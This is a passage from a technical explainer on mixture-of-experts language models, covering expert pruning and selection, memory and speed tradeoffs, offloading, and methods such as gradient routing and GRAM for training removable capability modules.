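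Reports also disagree about how many experts Qwen3-30B-A3B can lose. In *OMP-MoE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed half the experts and retained 93.3% of the model's performance. In *PRIME*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the model still performed well after REAP removed 25% of its experts, but collapsed on every kind of test at 44%. They calibrated on 32 passages of mixed web text, code and mathematics, whereas Lasby and colleagues used 1,024 passages, mostly from the domain they were testing. This may explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues propose deleting some experts and merging others by averaging the weights of similar ones. At 44%, their method scored 87.5 on GSM8K, compared with 91.4 for the full model.

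Academic tests may still make pruning look safer than it is. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tested it on five tasks from the products of Hostinger, the web-hosting company where they work. Each task had 2,000 test cases in 17 to 35 languages. They calibrated both models on real conversations and removed experts with REAP:

| Task | Qwen3-30B, full | 25% removed | 50% removed | Nemotron, full | 25% removed | 50% removed |
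|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting colours or fonts in a request | 98.8 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 94.7 |
| Extracting a brand name | 64.8 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 28.7 |
| Categorising a product | 81.7 | 80.7 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 56.9 |
| Describing a web domain | 93.5 | 80.5 | 71.3 | 58.8 | 52.9 | 36.8 |
| Writing an email template | 70.2 | 71.1 | 45.3 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 2.9 |

With a quarter of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B lost almost nothing on the short-answer tasks but 13 points on domain descriptions. With half removed, it lost 22 points on descriptions and 25 on emails. Nemotron, NVIDIA's model of similar size, degraded more. REAP did significantly better than REAM, a recent merging method, in 16 of 20 comparisons and significantly worse in two. Rasymas and Kvedaras advise removing no more than 25% of experts in products that generate text. They compressed each model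 only once per setting, so a different calibration sample could change the results.

### Why choosing for each prompt is difficult

One fixed subset of experts has to serve every prompt, so choosing a new subset for each prompt should waste less memory. But each layer's choice of experts depends on the layers before it. The router in layer 20, for example, scores experts using the vector that the first 19 layers produced. If some of those layers' experts are missing, the vector changes, which changes the scores. Finding out which experts the full model would use therefore requires running the full model on the prompt first. A machine that can't hold the full model in memory could load one layer at a time from slower storage, but it would have to do this again for every new prompt.

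Even a full first pass covers only the prompt, and the reply may need other experts, as the gpt-oss experiment showed. In *Dynamic Expert Pruning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Koo, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) gave one model different roles, such as planner or programmer, and found that the model used different experts for different roles. The difference disappeared when the model processed identical text in each role, so the instructions affected routing by changing what the model wrote.

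A developer could avoid the first pass by preparing a few subsets of experts and having a classifier pick one. This would resemble the prompt-based routing that Shi and colleagues compared with FlexOlmo. Koo and colleagues trained a small predictor to choose the experts directly. The predictor, which uses a language model with half a billion parameters, takes the role's instructions and the task as input and scores every expert in every layer. The large model then keeps the top-scoring experts for the whole reply.

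The predictor was trained on about 1,500 recorded exchanges. Training rewarded it for predicting the experts with the highest REAP scores on each recorded reply, and penalised it when the reduced model's next-token probabilities differed from the full model's. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B on six tasks. The full model averaged 82.2.

| How the experts were chosen | Half kept | Quarter kept |
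|---|---|---|
| One subset, by frequency of use | 46.7 | 1.2 |
| One subset, by REAP | 54.0 | 6.7 |
| One set of merged experts | 67.3 | 5.8 |
| A new subset for each prompt | 75.9 | 63.4 |

The per-prompt method has a large lead at a quarter, but the other methods had to cover all six tasks with one set of experts. A developer who knows the tasks in advance could prepare a subset for each, and this comparison doesn't show how much the predictor would improve on that.

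The predictor also did worse on tasks it wasn't trained on. A version trained on three other tasks scored 48.9 on MMLU with half the experts and 15.6 with a quarter, compared with 68.3 for the full model. On DeepSeek-V2.5, which is from a different model family, the method averaged 51.7 with half the experts and 6.9 with a quarter, down from 70.7.

### Changing experts only occasionally

A model can keep a set of experts until it has a good reason to change, instead of fixing the choice for a whole reply. Ordinary MoEs don't do this. In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) found that the active experts in a layer changed at about 94% of tokens in gpt-oss-20b and at practically every token in Qwen3-Next-80B.

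One method adds a small controller to each layer of gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and runs four for each token. The controller limits the router to 16 of the layer's experts, or 8 in a stricter version. At each token, it uses the vector arriving at its layer to either keep the current set or select another. The method needs no first pass because each controller acts only after the earlier layers have run.

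Shen and Henderson trained the controllers by reinforcement learning. The reward was higher when the modified model gave its tokens probabilities close to the original model's, and each change of experts incurred a fixed penalty. They also made small adjustments to the model's own weights.

| Version | MATH | MMLU | Multilingual MMLU | Tokens at which a layer changes its set (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
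| Original model | 71.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 58.6% |
| 16 allowed, low switching cost | 64.0 | 72.5 | 59.5 | 4.1% |
| 16 allowed, high switching cost | 55.0 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 1.2% |
| 16 fixed, chosen by frequency | 53.5 | 55.5 | 42.0 | 0% |
| 8 allowed, low switching cost | 27.5 | 48.5 | 39.0 | 9.2% |

The 58.6% figure is lower than the 94% above because it is based on a set of 16 experts that changes only when the router selects an expert outside that set.

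With 16 experts, the controlled model kept about 90% of the original's accuracy. Each score comes from only 200 questions, so its margin of error is about 6 or 7 points. The comparison with the fixed subset is also biased in the controller's favor, because only the controlled model received extra training.

The model has 24 layers, each with its own controller, so at a rate of 4.1%, about one layer changes its set of experts at every token on average. At 1.2%, one of the 24 layers changes its set about every three or four tokens. The unused experts also have to stay available in ordinary memory or on disk, so this method is better suited to running the model on a machine with too little graphics memory than to letting a developer withhold an expert.

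### How a wrong choice shows

The most severe failures come from calibrating on the wrong text. When Dong and colleagues chose half of DeepSeek-R1's experts using general web pages, the model scored zero on both AIME and a programming test, compared with 79.2 and 61.1 when they used suitable examples. Calibration can also fail when the text is on the right subject but has the wrong form. DeepSeek-V3 scored 15.0 on the programming test when its experts were chosen using only the problems, and 47.9 when they were chosen using only the model's answers. Refusals could degrade in the same way if the calibration data contains no harmful requests.

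A conversation that changes subject causes a similar problem. Dong and colleagues tested their half-size versions of DeepSeek-R1 on subjects other than the one they had calibrated for:

| Experts chosen for | AIME | Programming | Science | Medicine | Finance | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| Programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
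| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |
| Full model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |

If a user keeps the experts chosen for mathematics and then asks medical questions, the model would answer about half as many correctly. Its scores would still be far from zero, so choosing experts for one subject doesn't reliably prevent the model from answering questions on other subjects correctly.

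For mixed subjects, Dong and colleagues averaged the experts' scores over all the subjects and chose one subset. It scored an average of 61.5 across the eight tests, compared with 66.6 for separate subsets, and most of the loss was in finance. Other methods can fail on a whole task while doing well on the rest. In Koo and colleagues' tests, the half-size subset chosen by frequency scored 95.3 on GSM8K but 2.9 on programming problems.

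A badly chosen subset often makes the model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. In another comparison by Koo and colleagues, the model averaged 3,365 tokens per problem with only the experts chosen by frequency, and 1,905 with all experts. Rasymas and Kvedaras saw the same problem after removing half of Qwen3-30B's experts with REAP. The pruned model reached the limit on 102 of 2,000 email answers, compared with 6 for the full model.

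Pruning also did subtler damage to format and language. Most of the loss on email templates came from answers that broke a basic requirement, such as fitting on a phone screen. Answers that met every requirement scored 76.5 on average, close to the full model's 79.2. In domain descriptions, the pruned models more often copied the English opening "This domain" from the prompt before continuing in the requested language. This happened in 3.3% of non-English answers from the full model, 11.5% with a quarter of the experts removed, and 17.0% with half removed. The calibration text may have contributed, since at least 68% of it was English and only 8.7% of its tokens came from answers.

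An average score can also hide changes that cancel out. With a quarter of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B lost only one point on product categorisation. It failed on 4.8% of the cases that the full model had got right, but succeeded on almost as many that the full model had got wrong.

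## What dropping experts saves in memory, time and money

A developer who accepts these losses gets a smaller model. The memory saving is large and easy to estimate. Whether the model also becomes faster or cheaper to run depends on how many people use it at once and how similar their requests are.

### Memory and computation

EMO has 14 billion total and 1 billion active parameters, and each layer runs eight of its 128 experts for each token. Let e be the size of one expert from every layer, added together, and s the size of everything else, such as the attention weights. In billions of parameters,

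$$s + 128e = 14, \qquad s + 8e = 1$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 120e = 13, so e is about 0.108 billion and s about 0.13 billion. A weight stored at 16 bits takes up two bytes, which gives these estimates:

| Experts kept per layer | Total parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 14.0 billion | 28 GB | 1 billion |
| 32 | 3.6 billion | 7.2 GB | 1 billion |
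| 16 | 1.9 billion | 3.7 GB | 1 billion |
| 8 | 1.0 billion | 2.0 GB | 1 billion |

Wang and colleagues give rounded totals, so the smaller figures could be off by several hundred megabytes. A running model also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation, and dropping experts doesn't reduce the memory they take up.

The last column stays the same because the model still runs eight experts for each token, however many the developer has dropped. Dropping experts therefore saves memory but no computation per token, whereas active-expert reduction saves computation but no memory.

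FlexOlmo has 37 billion total parameters, 20 billion of them active, and runs four of its eight experts for each token. The same calculation gives 4.25 billion parameters per expert and 3 billion for everything else. At 16 bits per parameter, the full model needs 74 GB of memory. Dropping the news expert saves 8.5 GB but no computation, because each token still uses four of the remaining seven experts. Computation falls only when fewer than four experts are left. A version with just the public and mathematics experts would have 11.5 billion parameters and use all of them for every token.

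Shi and colleagues also put the computation needed to run their three-expert version of FlexOlmo at 2.5 times that of a dense 7B model, somewhat more than the 2.2 times that its count of active weights would suggest. Anyone who needs only general ability would do better with the dense model.

### Why speed depends on the number of requests

A server handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the reply one token at a time (decoding). It usually decodes several requests together, and their number is the batch size. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that decoding small batches is limited by how fast the processor can read weights from memory, not by its arithmetic speed. At each step, it has to read the weights of every expert that at least one token in the batch uses. Even at a batch size of 256, each routed expert in the models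 they studied handled at most 32 tokens per step on average, too few to keep the arithmetic units busy.

If each of B tokens picked k of N experts at random, the expected number of different experts to read in a layer would be

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{B}\right)$$

For a layer of EMO's size, treating all 128 experts as routed, this gives:

| Batch size | All 128 kept, 8 per token | All 128 kept, 6 per token | 32 kept, 8 per token |
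|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 52 | 41 | 29 |
| 32 | 112 | 100 | 32 |
| 128 | 128 | 128 | 32 |

A large batch uses almost every expert, even though each token uses only eight. Running six experts per token instead of eight therefore cuts reads of expert weights by a quarter for a single request, but by almost nothing for a batch of 128. Consistent with this, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that keeping about two thirds of the active experts made decoding 15 to 28% faster at batch size 8, but at most 5% faster on four of six models at batch size 128.

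Dropping experts doesn't speed up the model for a single user if the full model already fitted in memory, because the server still reads eight experts for each token. But with 128 requests, the server reads 32 experts per layer instead of 128.

This probably overstates the gain for EMO. If all 128 requests are about medicine, the full model's router already sends most tokens to the same few experts, so the server would read far fewer than 128 experts even without dropping any. Dropping experts would reduce reads more in an ordinary MoE, whose tokens spread more widely, but such a model often doesn't work well with only a quarter of its experts.

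### When users need different experts

All the requests in the last column of the table have to suit the same 32 experts. On a shared server, they usually won't.

If 128 people used EMO at once, 16 on each of eight subjects, a provider could run a separate 32-expert copy for each subject. The eight copies would take up 58 GB, compared with 28 GB for one full model. Even four copies would take up more memory than the full model. Sixteen requests are enough to use nearly all the experts in a copy, so at each step the server would read about 29 billion weights across the eight copies, instead of 14 billion with the full model.

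The provider could instead store each expert once and load only those that at least one subject needs. If each subject needed a random 32 of the 128 experts, four subjects would together need about 88 experts, eight would need about 115 and sixteen about 127. Related subjects would share more experts than random subsets do, so the number would grow more slowly for a law firm than for a general chatbot. A service open to everyone would still soon have to load nearly all the experts.

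A third arrangement keeps the full model loaded and blocks certain experts for certain users. Requests with different permissions can still share a batch, because the server can block different experts for different tokens. But this saves no memory, so a provider who wants to save memory as well as withhold a capability needs separate servers for users with and without access to it.

Sharing a model also spreads its memory use across users. Dropping 96 of EMO's experts saves about 21 GB. For one person running the model alone, that can be enough to make it fit on their graphics card. On a server that handles 100 requests at once, the saving is 0.21 GB per request.

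### Small models and quantization

A developer can also train a small model directly. EMO's subsets mostly did slightly better than small models on single subjects and worse on mixed ones. Training a small model costs much more than selecting 32 experts from a finished EMO, which takes a few example prompts. Training computation depends mainly on the active parameters and the amount of text, so an MoE with 1 billion active parameters takes about as much computation to train with 32 experts as with 128, if the text is the same. But someone has to train EMO first, so subsets are the better choice mainly when many people need different specialists from the same model.

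Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, is a stronger competitor. In *Every Expert Counts*, Saab (2026) tested it on the instruction-tuned version of OLMoE, with the routed experts at 4 bits and the rest of the model at 16. The method divides each row of an expert's weights into groups of 128 and stores one scale for each group, equal to the largest absolute weight divided by 7. It then rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of the scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the scale is 0.10, and a weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.20. Including the scales, each expert weight takes about 0.52 bytes instead of 2.

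On one NVIDIA L4 graphics card, GPU memory use fell from 14.2 to 4.1 GiB, and generation became 47% faster, rising from 21.7 to 31.9 tokens per second. Accuracy on 12,450 multiple-choice questions fell from 70.9% to 70.4%. This loss is small but probably real, since its 95% confidence interval is 0.1 to 1.0 points. The comparison with pruning is incomplete because these questions don't test long answers, which worsened most when Rasymas and Kvedaras removed experts.

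By the same formula, EMO with all its experts at 4 bits and its other weights at 16 bits would take up 7.4 GB, nearly the same as the 7.2 GB for a quarter of the experts at 16 bits. The quantized model would still cover every subject. Nobody appears to have published this test on EMO, but the OLMoE result suggests that a developer short of memory should usually quantize first. If the model is still too large, they can also drop experts. EMO with 32 experts at 4 bits would need about 2 GB.

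### Streaming experts instead of dropping them

A developer can also keep every expert but store most of them outside the GPU, in the computer's ordinary memory or on disk, and fetch each one when the router selects it. This is called offloading, or streaming when the experts come from disk. It reduces the GPU memory needed without making any subject unavailable.

According to *PagedMoE* (2026), the routed experts in Qwen3.5-397B hold 386.55 billion parameters, of which each token uses 7.55 billion. Storing all the routed experts at 4 bits per parameter would take about 193 GB, far more memory than most personal computers have.

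Reading experts from disk is slow. On the desktop computer tested in *Cacheable by Design* (2026), the disk delivered about 2.4 GB per second, while the graphics card's own memory was roughly 180 times faster. Eight of EMO's experts at 16 bits take up 1.7 GB, so fetching them from that disk would take 0.7 seconds for every token, compared with about 4 milliseconds from the card's memory.

Transferring experts slows prefill less than decoding, because one transferred expert can process many prompt tokens. *CCAMoE* (2026) explains that decoding can't hide the delay in the same way because each request has only one new token to process, and the next step can't start until that token is known.

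Saab measured the cost of fetching experts from ordinary memory, with replies of 128 tokens. All but the first row use 4-bit experts.

| Experts in GPU memory, per layer | GPU memory (GiB) | Tokens per second | Delay before first token (ms) | Data moved per reply (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64, at 16 bits | 14.2 | 21.7 | 79 | 0 |
| All 64 | 4.1 | 31.9 | 34 | 0 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 21.7 | 211 | 9.1 |
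| 16 | 1.8 | 17.7 | 290 | 21.4 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 15.8 | 341 | 30.0 |

With room in GPU memory for only 16 of the 64 experts per layer, the model still ran at more than half the speed it reached with all 64 there. Dropping the other 48 would end the transfers and probably bring the speed back to around 32 tokens per second. It would also free the 3.1 GiB of ordinary memory that holds the full set. But the developer would lose three quarters of the experts to make the model 1.8 times as fast, and nobody trained it to work with so few.

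Offloading looks better still when several requests share each transferred expert. In Saab's batch test with one request, the 16-expert version generated 15.7 tokens per second, compared with 32.1 for the 16-bit model. With eight requests, it generated 90.0 tokens per second in total, compared with 65.3 for the 16-bit model. Saab measured each batch size only once, so these figures are rough.

If an expert isn't in the GPU's memory, the computer can run it on the CPU, using the weights already in main memory, instead of moving it to the GPU. *FreeToken* (2026) points out that always moving experts can leave the CPU idle, while never moving them leaves the connection to the GPU idle, and that the best mix of the two depends on the machine.

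Streaming from disk depends even more on how often the needed experts are already in memory. *CECAR* (2026) gives timings for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 per token. Each read from disk takes 2.62 milliseconds, and the computation takes 43 milliseconds per token. The cache, which holds recently loaded experts in memory, has room for 24 of the 128 experts in each layer.

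| Method | Disk reads per token | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch every expert from disk | 384 | 1,049 | 0.95 |
| Cache the most recently used experts | 137 | 401 | 2.5 |
| Route with the cache in mind | 13 | 82 | 12.2 |
| Drop all but 24 experts per layer | 0 | 43 | 23 |

The third row is the paper's own method, whose measured speed was 12.5 tokens per second. The last row is an estimate that removes the disk reads and leaves the computation unchanged. Dropping the other 104 experts would be about twice as fast as the best streaming method, but Koo and colleagues' tests showed that this model performs badly even when it keeps a fixed quarter of its experts. Streaming with a good cache is the better choice here unless the task is very narrow.

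Disk speed isn't always the main limit, however. In *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, Stevens (2026) ran a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash from which someone had already removed experts with REAP. It still had 150 billion parameters and took up 84.7 GB, more than the laptop's 61 GB of memory, so the program kept the rest on disk. With no GPU that the program could use, the laptop generated 1.11 tokens per second. The disk spent less than 11 seconds reading during a three-minute reply, although Stevens had expected it to be the main reason for the slow speed. An infinitely fast disk would have raised the speed only to about 1.18 tokens per second.

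Dropping enough experts to fit the remaining model in memory would have left the maximum speed about the same, since each token would still run six experts per layer on the same slow processor. Stevens didn't compare the pruned model's quality with the original's.

Other people have streamed even larger models. In *180B Parameters, 32GB of RAM*, Ziadé (2026) streamed a 180-billion-parameter MoE from disk on a laptop, at a generation speed within 6% of that of Strata, a program built for this purpose. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, relayed a demonstration of Qwen3.5-397B running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second, at which a 60-token reply takes 100 seconds. Smaller models are more practical on phones. *DraftExpert* (2026) streamed 4-bit experts from a phone's flash storage and generated about 10 tokens per second on two models with 64 routed experts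 per layer.

### Who gains, and who serves subsets today

Dropping experts could help phones most, because a phone has little memory and only one user. That user changes subject, so one permanent subset of experts isn't enough, but the phone can load a new subset for each prompt. At 2.4 GB per second, loading a quarter of EMO's experts takes about 3 seconds. Fetching eight experts from disk for every token of a 200-token reply, with no cache, would take almost two and a half minutes.

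Apple has built a product, AFM 3 Core Advanced, on roughly this principle. Apple says the full model stays in flash storage while a small, always-loaded part reads the prompt and selects a fixed set of experts. It says it chose this design because flash storage is too slow to swap experts for every token. Shen and Henderson's controllers change experts only occasionally for the same reason. In another passage that Willison quotes, Apple adds that the model periodically reselects its experts while it writes, and that the number of active parameters depends on the use.

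According to The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri*, Apple's model has 20 billion parameters but loads only 1 to 4 billion at a time, in addition to shared experts that are always on. It powers more expressive voices and better dictation in Apple's 2026 software. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* reports that it runs on phones with 12 GB of memory. Loading all 20 billion parameters would take 40 GB at 16 bits each. Even at 4 bits, they would take 10 GB, leaving 2 GB for everything else on the phone.

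This is the closest known case of a developer serving expert subsets in production. But Apple keeps all the experts on the phone and can load any of them for a new prompt, so the design saves working memory but not storage, and it doesn't withhold any experts. Apple also fixes the active parameters for each prompt, so choosing a smaller set reduces computation too, unlike dropping experts from EMO.

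Dropping experts permanently is most useful on a private server with one task. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise patient notes can choose a subset of experts once, test it on its own notes and buy a graphics card with less memory. If many staff use the model at the same time, the server may also read fewer weights at each step. Pruned models such as the one Stevens ran are already available to download for this kind of use.

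A large service open to everyone gains the least from dropping experts. Its users together need nearly all the experts, its batches keep those experts busy, and it spreads the cost of memory over many requests. The exception would be a service with enough traffic on one subject, such as programming, to fill whole servers. Each of those servers, like the hospital's, could then drop the experts its subject doesn't need. No developer is publicly known to run such a service on expert subsets, or to give different customers different subsets of one MoE.

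## Training a hazardous capability into a removable module

The tests on Command A+ showed that a developer who wants to withhold virology from some customers can't rely on dropping experts from an ordinary MoE. The developer could instead decide before training which part of the network will learn virology. A single training run could then produce one version with virology for a vetted laboratory and another without it for the general public.

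Each version would have its own capability profile, the set of capabilities the developer wants it to have. Developers can already restrict a model by teaching it to refuse or by screening its answers, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a clever prompt or fine-tuning can bring it out.

### Data filtering as the standard of comparison

Data filtering leaves the data on a subject out of training. Researchers judge other methods against it because a filtered model never learned from that data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested it on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with filtering individual tokens, for example by replacing each medical token with a placeholder.

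With this kind of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams, but its scores on other subjects did not noticeably drop. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

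Filtering needs a separate training run for every capability profile, and it needs accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. Using it would discard over 8% of the training data.

### Gradient routing

A model learns by backpropagation. After each prediction, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer block some gradients depending on the text. They replace a layer's output h with

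$$h' = m\,h + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(h)$$

Here stop(h) has the same value as h but passes no gradient back, so h′ always equals h and the prediction doesn't change. The weights that produced h are updated as usual where the mask m is 1, but receive no gradient through h where it is 0. The whole network can therefore help predict a virology token while only a chosen part is updated on it.

In one test, the team made a model with 303 million parameters learn the word "California" through a single number in its internal vectors. That number came to represent a broader concept that also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which the team had not routed.

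Researchers tested removal by training a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and routing words from stories that mention trees or forests to extra neurons. They then deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than data filtering did, though the model also got worse at other stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

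They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 nats on papers about hazardous biology and by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text, then retrained it on two of the biology papers. After that, its loss was higher than the original model's by 0.18 nats on hazardous biology and 0.03 nats on web text. Some of the removal lasted, but an increase of 0.18 nats raises perplexity by only about 20%.

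### Selective gradient masking

Blocking gradients at a layer's output also changes the gradients that reach earlier weights, which disrupts training. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate every gradient normally, then set some to zero just before updating the weights. They reserve one attention head and 64 feedforward neurons in each layer for the subject they want to remove.

| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
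|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Run and learn | Run but don't learn |
| Labelled as general | Switched off | Run and learn |
| Unlabelled | Run and learn | Run and learn |

The second row teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights.

The team trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, the leakage into the other weights was equivalent to training on less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

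A more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter in the comparison left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each result.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
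|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative figures mean the filtered models outperformed the ordinary one, because they used the freed compute on other subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, but it damaged neighbouring subjects more than the weak filter did. It was also the only method that made the model worse at everything else.

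Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to relearn biology. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, returned to the ordinary model's level after 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models each needed 92 million.

The version for trusted users was much less successful. Before deletion, the masked model was so weak at biology that an ordinary model could match it with 85% less compute. Letting biology text update more of the shared weights reduced this compute gap to 30%, but it also made deletion less effective, lowering the gap after deletion to 88%. A developer who wants both versions has to balance how well the module learns a subject against how well deleting it removes that subject.

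### How GRAM trains its modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, make this balance adjustable. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), comes from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Each layer has an ordinary feedforward block, the core block, and one much smaller block for each subject that the developer may want to withhold. These smaller blocks are the modules. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are switched on:

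$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The setting m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core block processes every token, like a shared expert. GRAM has no router, so the modules don't compete for tokens. During training, the label on a batch of text determines which modules run. After training, the developer chooses which modules to turn on.

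Two probabilities control which weights learn. In the table, which uses virology as an example, "shared weights" means all weights outside the modules, including the core block and the attention weights.

| Batch | How often | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | p_as | Shared weights, virology module | Shared weights, virology module |
| Virology | 1 − p_as | Shared weights, virology module | Virology module only |
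| General text | p_cr | Shared weights, one random module | Shared weights, that module |
| General text | 1 − p_cr | Shared weights | Shared weights |

Raising p_as lets the shared weights learn more virology, which makes the full version better at the subject but leaves more of that knowledge in the model after the developer deletes the module. Raising p_cr trains the core block to work with different modules switched on, so general ability depends less on the capability profile.

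### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure both effects with the compute ratio. They first train a baseline, an ordinary model, on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. For any other model, they find the training step at which the baseline had the same loss, then divide by the step that corresponds to the baseline's final loss. To do this, they fit a curve to the baseline's loss after s steps and invert it:

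$$L(s) = A(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

Here ℓ is the model's loss on a subject, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted to the baseline's results.

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.50 on virology, with s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1. A version without the virology module has a loss of 2.70. The baseline passed that level after

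$$100{,}000 \times \left(\frac{2.50}{2.70}\right)^{1/0.1} \approx 46{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

The compute ratio is therefore 0.46. A ratio of 1 means a model matches the baseline, and a lower ratio is better for a withheld subject. In this example, a ratio of 0.60 would correspond to a loss of 2.63, only 0.13 nats above the baseline's. A model with that ratio can still predict virology text quite well, partly because general text teaches it grammar and much of the vocabulary.

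### Tests on children's stories

The first experiment used 2 million computer-written stories on 48 topics. A model with 26 million parameters had modules for four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. The comparison covered several other methods:

- Data filtering trained five separate models, one on the 44 general topics alone and four that each added one of the remaining topics.
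- The adapter method trained a model on general topics, froze it, and then trained a low-rank adapter for each other topic. An adapter stores its changes as the product of two thin matrices, like FlexMoRE's compressed experts.
- A similar method fine-tuned a full copy of the general model for each topic.
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method, fine-tuned the baseline to make its predictions on withheld topics as uncertain as possible.

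The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, the team fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from each withheld topic.

| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics withheld | Withheld, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| One fine-tuned copy per topic | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
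| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM scored very close to filtering in every column. Adapters had a wider gap between kept and withheld topics, but scored lower on general topics. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning. DEMix's low scores on withheld topics are weak evidence of successful removal, because it did badly on everything. It has no shared core block, so each small expert had to learn basic language from its own topic.

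The researchers also gave the models the opening of a story in which a boy called Samuel wakes to a whirring noise outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien. With the module off, it still wrote a sensible story, but Samuel found that the noise came from tiny robots working in the fields.

Varying p_as on the same stories, with p_cr fixed at 0.5, showed the trade-off clearly:

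| p_as | General topics | Topics kept | Topics withheld | Withheld, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With p_cr at 0, turning a module on lowered general ability from 0.98 to 0.87, because the modules had never run on general text during training. With p_cr at 1, the core block had become dependent on a module being on and scored only 0.79 without one. Roland and colleagues recommend setting p_cr between 0.2 and 0.5 and p_as between 0.3 and 0.5.

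The method also worked with more topics. As the number of modules rose from 4 to 20, scores stayed around 0.9 on general and kept topics and between 0.65 and 0.74 on withheld topics.

### Tests on four real subjects

The second experiment used 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The models trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. Because the general data included scientific papers, the modules had to learn the subjects themselves and not just the style of papers.

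GRAM and adapters both roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects that were kept and on the subjects that were withheld. Filtering took five training runs to produce five profiles, while the other two methods each used the compute of one run. Each GRAM module has 49 million parameters, so storing all four makes the model about a quarter larger.

The team then tried to restore each withheld subject by fine-tuning on 512 passages, about 1.3% of the subject's training text. They trained for up to 200 passes over the sample and kept the best result. GRAM and adapters resisted this about as well as filtering, but MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The test simulates an attacker with little data. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or compute could partly restore the subject even in a filtered model.

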